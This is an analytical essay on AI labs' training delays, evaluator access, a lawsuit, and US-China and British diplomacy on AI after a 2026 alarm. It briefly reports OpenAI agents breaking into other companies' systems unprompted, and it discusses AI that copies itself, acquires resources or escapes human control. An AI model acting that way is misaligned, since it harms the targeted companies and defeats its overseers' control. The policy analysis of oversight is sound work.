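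As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training a model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. This was a small step towards preventing recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one while people understand little of the process. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic and OpenAI both kept their promises about evaluators. In October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow cuts. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups work within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Since METR works with both companies, it could in principle tell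 each whether the other was keeping a promise to slow down, if both allowed it to. The companies had asked all summer for a way to verify a slowdown, and these arrangements are the closest either has come to building one.

Neither company stopped releasing models. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, about a month after postponing it, and by December was selling a newer version. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, the month its next pre-training run should have begun. Finished models take time to reach the market, so customers may not notice a delay in training until well into 2027.

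### How much time the delays bought

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates what Anthropic's measures would achieve. He works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a pause as soon as possible. In his group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Research continues while the training run waits, so Anthropic can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November.

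Lifland expects more from waiting periods, because they interrupt the cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next. These are his median estimates if a developer kept up the wait throughout rapid self-improvement.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

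The estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. But the delay that Amodei calls very substantial plausibly hurts Anthropic much more than it slows AI. Roussel and colleagues' model gave a similar result for a country that pauses alone.

How much a delay of a few months helps depends on how long safety research needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would require slowing down for many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States would need an agreement with China. If Lifland is right, the delays so far are useful mainly as practice for a longer slowdown.

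The two essays of 30 November also differed in how much they committed their authors to. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" while calling it imperative to continue building smarter AI. They want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new level of capability. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI had paused its own training twice. But the proposed limits have no number, so nobody can break them, and Altman and Brockman were proposing standards for all developers, which don't bind OpenAI until others adopt them.

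### Alarm, staff or their own accidents?

OpenAI's own failures best explain its pauses. Each pause followed an incident, and the company stated what it would have to fix before it resumed. It might still have behaved differently in a calmer month. By late September the public was watching for accidents, senators were asking about the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI would have looked absurd if it had carried on as normal just after its head had called for a slowdown. The alarm cannot explain the July pause, but it may have made the September one broader or more public.

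OpenAI was also short of computing power. In September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because existing subscribers were using Astra so heavily. The shortage would have made pausing its training a smaller sacrifice, if it could use some of the same chips to serve customers, but there is no evidence that this was the main motive.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain because no accident forced it. The company had wanted a slower industry since at least June. That month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's head, Amodei, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. According to Constantin, Altman said in September that pacing had been a primary topic inside OpenAI for weeks. So the heads of both companies were already moving towards a call for slower development, and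 the alarm determined when they made it and how many people heard it. Amodei could hardly have written 4,000 words about a new conviction in the four days after Coxon resigned, though he may have sharpened an argument he already had.

Anthropic went beyond calling for a slowdown and delayed a training run. In July, Amodei had signed a petition that said no company could slow down alone, but by November his own company was doing so for six weeks. Two things had changed. Anthropic had publicly said that it wanted a slower pace, so doing nothing would have hurt its reputation. OpenAI had also lost time. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, estimates that safety problems had slowed OpenAI that autumn by about as much as Anthropic's delay. A company risks much less by holding back for six weeks when its closest rival has just done the same, as the theory of assurance games predicts,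 even if the rival stopped because of an accident.

Staff probably contributed too. Executives had learned from the petition how many of their researchers were worried, and from Coxon that one of them could set off a national argument by leaving. But employees do not all want the same thing. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) mentions an Axios report that some at Anthropic had come to expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems. Amodei disputed the reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI.

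Dearnaley also defends Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether, using a version of Tan's saviour premium. If AI is 80% likely to turn out well when Anthropic builds it first and 60% likely when anyone else does, stopping alone lowers the chance of a good outcome. But people at OpenAI can make the same calculation with the names reversed. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing to superintelligence to set an example on safety, Anthropic leads others to race on both.

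### The suspicion that it was marketing

In September Anthropic was weeks away from going public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, so many people saw Hubinger's statement as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, quoted by Berkowitz, accused Amodei of wanting to end open-source AI and put "enormous technological and economic power" in Anthropic's hands.

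The charge fits Anthropic's policy requests better than it fits its warnings. Its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. She also asked for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. Anthropic could meet such rules more easily than a small competitor could, and developers of open models would find them hardest to meet. Anthropic's leaders could want these rules both to help their business and to prevent a disaster, and nobody outside the company can measure how much each motive matters.

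Telling the public that a company's own staff put the chance of extinction at one in ten is a strange way to sell its shares. It might persuade investors that the technology is powerful, but it also invites regulation, lawsuits and resignations. Coxon gave up his shares, so he at least was not trying to raise their price.

Anthropic's delay to training is good evidence of its sincerity, if the delay was real. Another commenter on LessWrong wondered whether Anthropic had finished pre-training one set of models and planned to spend the following weeks refining them anyway, in which case it gave up nothing. A third noticed that the delay would end at about the time the new Congress met. But Anthropic's staff have shown that they will speak out, so the company would find it hard to hide a false claim about a pause. METR's six evaluators could settle the question, since they work inside Anthropic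 and it cannot veto what they publish.

### Free to slow down already

In response to the companies' appeals, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, said they were already free to slow down. He was right in one sense, since OpenAI had stopped training in July without asking anyone's permission, and Anthropic later did the same without having had an accident. Executives who say they cannot slow down by even a few weeks are exaggerating.

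But Sacks's reply does not address a longer slowdown. A company that stops for a year while its rivals continue loses most of its influence over how AI turns out, and may not make anyone safer. Developers would have to agree on a long pause together, and it was unclear whether they were allowed to. Amodei asked Washington for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that competitors could discuss safety. Governments would only have to permit the discussions, not take part in them. Constantin adds that Europe has no such exemption to offer. The European Commission stopped granting exemptions to individual companies in 2004, and its guidance on agreements between competitors gives some protection only to those about sustainability.

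The legal obstacle is real, but it does not fully excuse the companies, because they did not do everything they could have done separately. Any of them could have announced that it would pause for six months if named rivals did the same and let METR check. None made such an offer, though doing so might have carried some legal risk, since regulators can treat public signals between competitors as a kind of agreement. Amodei did say that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but that promise depends entirely on Anthropic's own judgement.

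### Investors, customers and recruits

In Europe's dispute over GM food, frightened customers had within months changed what companies could sell. AI companies faced no such pressure in the autumn of 2026. In the week of the alarm, OpenAI was turning away new subscribers to its most expensive plan because it could not serve them all. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's revenue had been roughly flat for two months, at about $50 billion a year, though the company said it was growing rapidly. Some worried customers may have left, but limited computing power and competition from Anthropic are at least as likely to explain the flat revenue, and customers who moved to Anthropic put no pressure on the industry as a whole to slow down.

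Investors had strong reasons to hope the alarm would pass. By late July roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and about a third of Americans' wealth was in the same shares. Many people who told pollsters they wanted slower development therefore stood to lose money from it through their savings and pensions. Investors who sold technology shares after the November election may have been worried about regulation, which public concern can bring about, rather than extinction.

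Recruits can put more pressure on a developer than most customers can. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies "become much more interested" in that practice. He considers this the main driver of his race to the top. It is a plausible account of how one company's caution could spread, but Amodei has more reason than anyone to believe it, and he gives no figures. Mowshowitz objects that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices whether or not they care about them, so rival companies may get a false impression of what recruits want.

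Bengio took the opposite view on 8 October in an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which urged worried employees to resign. If enough of them did, the companies would lose skills and the reassurance that careful people were in charge, though the resignations might again leave a less worried workforce behind. The events of that summer and autumn give some support to each side. Coxon had far more effect by leaving than he could have had in four months as a junior employee urging caution. But Hubinger, who was still in his job, made people take the warning seriously, and the petition was influential because more than 1,200 insiders had signed it.

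Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, joined its board and its safety committee on 9 September, the day after Coxon's announcement. Board members, unlike former employees, can vote against a training run. Christiano wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without better alignment.

There is little sign that either Bengio's appeal or the alarm left the companies short of staff. In November, Anthropic could still spare more than 100 engineers and researchers from its race with OpenAI.

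### Executives' warnings as evidence in court

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, Claims Journal reported. They asked the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced AI models. Their evidence includes statements by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

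If the plaintiffs won, a single court order would bind five of the leading American developers at once, which the petition's signatories said no company could achieve alone. Because the court would impose the halt, the five would not have to trust each other or obtain an antitrust exemption. The order would not stop Chinese developers, however. The plaintiffs would also have to persuade a judge that building a product that might one day cause a catastrophe is already an unfair business practice, and judges are usually reluctant to shut down an industry because of a forecast. Anthropic announced its delay in training three weeks after the case was filed, and Amodei did not mention the lawsuit among his reasons.

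Even a weak lawsuit can change executives' incentive to be honest about the danger of AI. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had won some credit for admitting the danger, but they also gave the plaintiffs much more to quote than people such as Jensen Huang, who compared AI to microwave ovens. If candour creates legal liability, company lawyers will advise against it, and the public will lose the warnings that have done most to make it worry. But companies can reduce that liability by acting on the danger they describe, so the lawsuit also gives those that have already spoken a reason to slow down. Amodei does not seem to be trying to escape the courts. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he says that obeying a future AI law should not protect companies from claims for harm they cause through carelessness.

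## The White House, Beijing and London after the September 2026 alarm

A California court could stop only American developers, and a long slowdown would also require China's participation. The two countries' presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, met twice within eleven weeks of the alarm. They agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither promised to slow AI development, and Trump continued to dismiss the American public's fears.

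### Trump's case for racing

Trump told reporters in Ireland in September 2026 that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). He also called fears of AI a "hoax". On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate the technology, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He said that America was ahead of China "by a lot" and that he would not stifle something that would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, but he promised to be very careful.

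Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", so his administration now calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI. American officials use the phrase for AI in general, including existing chatbots, and not only for AI that greatly exceeds human ability.

A president who believes that the danger of AI is imaginary and the prize enormous will see racing as obviously right. Public worry gives him no reason to change course unless it costs his party votes, and in November 2026 few people based their votes on AI. The president's tone softened slightly after the election. In September he was reluctant to add any guardrails, but on 19 November he told NBC that it would be good to have at least minimal ones, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he would not allow strong regulation.

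### The models that Washington stopped in June

Three months before the alarm, the same administration had interfered with the release of AI models more forcefully than Biden's ever had. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not require licensing, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis on Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), concludes that the United States now licenses models in practice.

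The legal basis for the withdrawal was national security. American export controls exist mainly to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries, and they don't authorize the Commerce Department to act on voters' fear of extinction. Outsiders can't examine the administration's reasoning in detail because, The Information reported, by early November it was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

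Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales of its best models, and Trump's government risked holding up a company that he wanted to beat China. So a government can stop a model without believing that AI might kill everyone, if it is worried enough about what an enemy could do with the model. A later president who feared losing control of AI could use the same power for that reason. But these measures dealt with the release of finished models, so companies could continue racing to superintelligence without releasing anything.

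### The Security Council session

On 23 September, at a UN Security Council meeting convened by France, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for the kind of international rules that Trump had rejected the day before. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes Altman as saying, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Amodei wanted governments to agree that AI must not help build biological weapons, work out how to verify what a model can do, and set common testing standards. Altman asked for fast, accurate incident reports and secure channels for governments and companies to share them.

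Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that the executives were admitting they could not prevent a disaster by themselves, and that "we cannot ignore them because they are right." The American representative, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios, answered that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global governance structure. This argument differs from Trump's. Someone who thinks the fears are a hoax might change his mind after a bad enough accident, but someone who took the fears seriously could still give Kratsios's answer if he thought that holding back was worse.

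China's ambassador, Fu Cong, did not ask for a pause either. He warned against countries "banding together" in technology and forcing others to take sides, spoke of unnamed powers seeking "digital hegemony", and recommended open-source models, which anyone can download and run. The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, so binding limits had no chance once Kratsios spoke. The session did produce common knowledge of a sort, because every government on the council heard the two companies say in public that they wanted rules and heard the American government refuse.

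### What the presidents agreed in Washington

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. He said that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. It adds that the two leaders had never before jointly addressed the warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

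The White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would meet again by November. It also announced a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough to report.

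The White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term for the technology. The Chinese government's version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints beside the American one, calls it AI throughout. The difference in terms hardly matters, but it shows that each government was free to describe the agreement in its own way.

The talks would have happened without the September alarm. Asia Times notes that on 21 July Reuters reported plans for an AI dialogue, the same day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, so officials must have begun planning before the public knew about that too. American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a first round under the new arrangement took place during trade talks before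 Xi's visit.

The events of that summer had more influence on the incident channel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent concentrated on it when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. By then it was widely known that an AI agent could attack a company without being ordered to. If the next target were a Chinese power station, the Chinese government would badly want to know whether the attack was an accident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) summarises an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in which Christopher LaRoche points out that, without shared criteria for giving notice, one side could still misread a technical failure as an attack.

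Some have compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The comparison is apt but less encouraging than it sounds. The two governments set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, because both feared an accidental war. Each had reason to want a hotline regardless of what weapons the other was building, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing for more than twenty years afterward.

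### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the dialogue carried no commitment to slow development. A week later EconoTimes observed that China's public summary did not list testing or human authority. By then neither government had announced a date for the November exchange.

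Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Trump said afterwards that they had discussed superintelligence and agreed that minimum guardrails were valuable, but had not gone into what "minimum" meant. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI so that it always stayed under human control. Neither that article nor Reuters' report of Bessent's remarks the next day mentions a separate session of the dialogue, so the presidents' conversation may have been the promised exchange.

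Bessent said on 20 November that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and called this one of the main achievements of the trip. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention the agreement. Bessent did not say what counts as major or how much a human must do, so an officer who approves a list of a hundred targets in a minute would count as involved.

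Biden and Xi had made a narrower version of this promise in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published that statement. The 2026 understanding covers more, but so far only one side has described it publicly. It would also do nothing to slow AI development, since a country can keep humans in charge of its weapons while its companies race to build superintelligence.

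The table sets out how much an outsider could check.

| Measure | Who announced or described it | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments | Whether officials met |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Whether it exists, but not whether a government kept an incident quiet |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump | Nothing, until someone defines them |
| Human involvement in major military actions | Bessent | Very little, because armies keep such decisions secret |
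| Tighter limits on China's access to AI chips | US Commerce Department | The rules themselves and, to some extent, sales |

The last row lists the only measure with an obvious cost, and the American government took it against China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad that Chinese companies can rent. Bessent saw no conflict between this and the military understanding. He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, an argument that makes fear of Chinese models a reason to build better American ones.

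In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the consultant George Chen says the two governments might begin with something easy, such as farm trade, because quick results could build trust. If so, the friendly atmosphere in Shenzhen could eventually help with AI. But a government might make a concession on soya beans whether or not it would give up a lead in AI.

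### What Chinese leaders believe

Chinese officials were discussing loss of control before the events of 2026. Xi told senior members of the Communist Party in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities, and asked for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. A safety framework that a national standards committee published in September 2024 was more specific, listing the risk that AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. The second edition, a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

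Some of China's best-known computer scientists go further. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, joined Hinton and Bengio in a March 2024 statement in Beijing that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the Security Council in July 2023 that people had given a future superintelligence no practical reason to protect them. These scientists have some standing with the leadership. Xi wrote to Yao in 2024 to praise his work in education, although the letter doesn't show that Xi accepts his views on AI.

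China's binding rules deal mostly with other dangers. Since 2023, companies offering chatbots and similar services to the public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, which is very concerned with the services' political content. Since September 2025 they have also had to label AI-generated content. China therefore had a regular system for controlling releases well before the American government improvised one. At the start of 2026 it had no legal limit on how capable a model could be or how much computing power a company could use to train it. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan aims to raise the use of AI agents and devices above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030.

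Xi announced no new limit in either of his autumn meetings with Trump. The foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke in October of guarding against risks and working out "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts*, 2026), but he announced no new limit either.

Public opinion matters in China, though less than in the United States. Chinese regulators certified two kinds of genetically modified rice as safe in 2009, but the government did not let farmers grow them commercially in the years that followed, partly because the public distrusted GM food. The Party dislikes widespread anger even though nobody can vote it out. But people would have eaten the rice every day, and surveys suggest that the Chinese public is more hopeful about AI than Americans are. If AI provokes unrest in China, it will more likely be over lost jobs than extinction.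 The Party can also censor a protest movement before it grows, so an alarm like the one that followed Coxon's resignation would have trouble spreading.

A Chinese decision to hold back would therefore probably begin with a few leaders and the experts they trust, as Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests did. Campaigners who want to change Chinese policy may achieve more by helping Chinese and foreign researchers meet than by trying to frighten the Chinese public.

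### Fear or tactics?

There are good reasons to think Chinese leaders are at least partly sincere. The warnings in their safety framework came two years before the Washington summit and were addressed largely to Chinese companies and regulators. The Party also tries hard to prevent any organisation in China from becoming powerful enough to challenge it, and an AI that escaped human control would pose the same threat. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries "have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe".

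On the other hand, talking about safety suits China. It has complained for years that American export controls hold back its companies, and shared rules would make those controls harder to defend. A country that is behind also benefits if the leader slows down. Fu Cong's support for open-source models is hard to reconcile with Xi's insistence on human control, because no government can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. A government whose main fear was losing control of AI would probably be less eager to release models this way, though China may have judged that today's open models are harmless enough.

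Chinese commentators are just as suspicious of the Americans. According to Asia Times, some said the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage after signing AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. The American agenda for the summit included protecting intellectual property as well as managing risk. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that in the spring Kratsios had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. If an exchange about testing revealed how good each side's models were, both Kratsios and Chinese officials would have a reason to want one.

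Trump's denial is no more reliable a guide to what American officials privately think. Admitting that AI might be catastrophic would make it harder for him to refuse regulation and could hurt a stock market that depends heavily on AI. Because both leaders have been saying what suits their interests, Xi would say much the same if he only wanted better chips, and Trump would still deny the risk in much the same way if he were secretly worried.

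A sacrifice that gained no advantage over the other country would be much better evidence. Gorbachev's unilateral halt to nuclear testing was such a sacrifice. A comparable step today would be for China to limit its own developers' largest training runs, or for the United States to impose a binding limit on American companies that it did not also use against China. Neither country had done so by early December. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June came closest, but it lasted less than three weeks, and a government worried only about foreign access would be expected to do the same.

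This uncertainty matters even if both governments are afraid. If Chinese officials think American talk of safety is a way to keep China behind, and American officials think Chinese talk of safety is a way to catch up, their real fears cannot help them cooperate.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain has no AI company close to winning the race, so it gives up less than the United States or China would by asking everyone to slow down. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point after which it would improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and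 incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on the subject.

Miliband had told the Security Council in September that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 year, so the plan was at least two months old when Burnham named it. Miliband spoke after the September alarm, and probably partly because of it. But Sunak had also made Britain a host after the 2023 warnings, and British governments of both parties evidently like the role.

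Two of the compact's four subjects could produce something that other countries can check. If companies had to disclose incidents and admit independent inspectors, governments would learn things that the incident channel between the United States and China lets each side conceal. But the G20 works by consensus and includes the United States and China. Kratsios has already rejected new global governance, so either the United States would have to change its position or Britain would have to accept a vague agreement. China and the United States signed the Bletchley declaration because it asked little of them.

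Britain has one way to act without them. Google DeepMind is based in London, so a British law could impose duties on a leading developer, though its American parent might move some of the work elsewhere. In September a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order protects Britain from being the only country to burden its industry, but it weakens the government's case because it is asking other countries to accept limits that it has not yet imposed at home.

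### Two countries still racing

The autumn of 2026 most resembles Preemption, the situation in Roussel and colleagues' four-situation model in which both countries race. In Trust, another of the four, each government would hold back if it were sure the other would too, and at least one of them would probably say so. But Trump and Xi met twice, and neither government announced that it would slow down if the other did.

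In the model, one government's disbelief can also lead a more worried rival to race. Suppose the United States has the same lead of 0.2 as in the earlier example, the speed gained by racing stays fixed, and the American government thinks that racing carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. It would race even if China paused, unless C, the harm from a catastrophe compared with the harm from defeat, were above about 8. A Chinese government that put the risk at 15% would join an American pause if its own C were above 3.6, but it would pause while the Americans raced only if its C were above 16. If its C were between 3.6 and 16, it would race only because the Americans did.

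American public concern might break this pattern if it led to a president who took the risk seriously, or to a Congress willing to override one who did not. Opinion polls and the 2026 election results give little reason to expect either soon. An accident could change officials' minds faster. The incident channel might help, since a government that learned of a rival's near-disaster would have better evidence of the risk than a speech provides.

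Even if two governments were both frightened of AI, they would need to agree on what to limit, and "human control" is too vague a term for that. A limit on the size of training runs, or a waiting period before developers use a new model to help build the next one, would be specific enough to make clear what counts as a violation. The governments would also need a way to detect violations. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation could start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder it. Shared testing methods would be a sensible place to start, because officials cannot verify a limit on capability until they agree on how to measure it.

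Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters listed tariffs as the unfinished business for that meeting.
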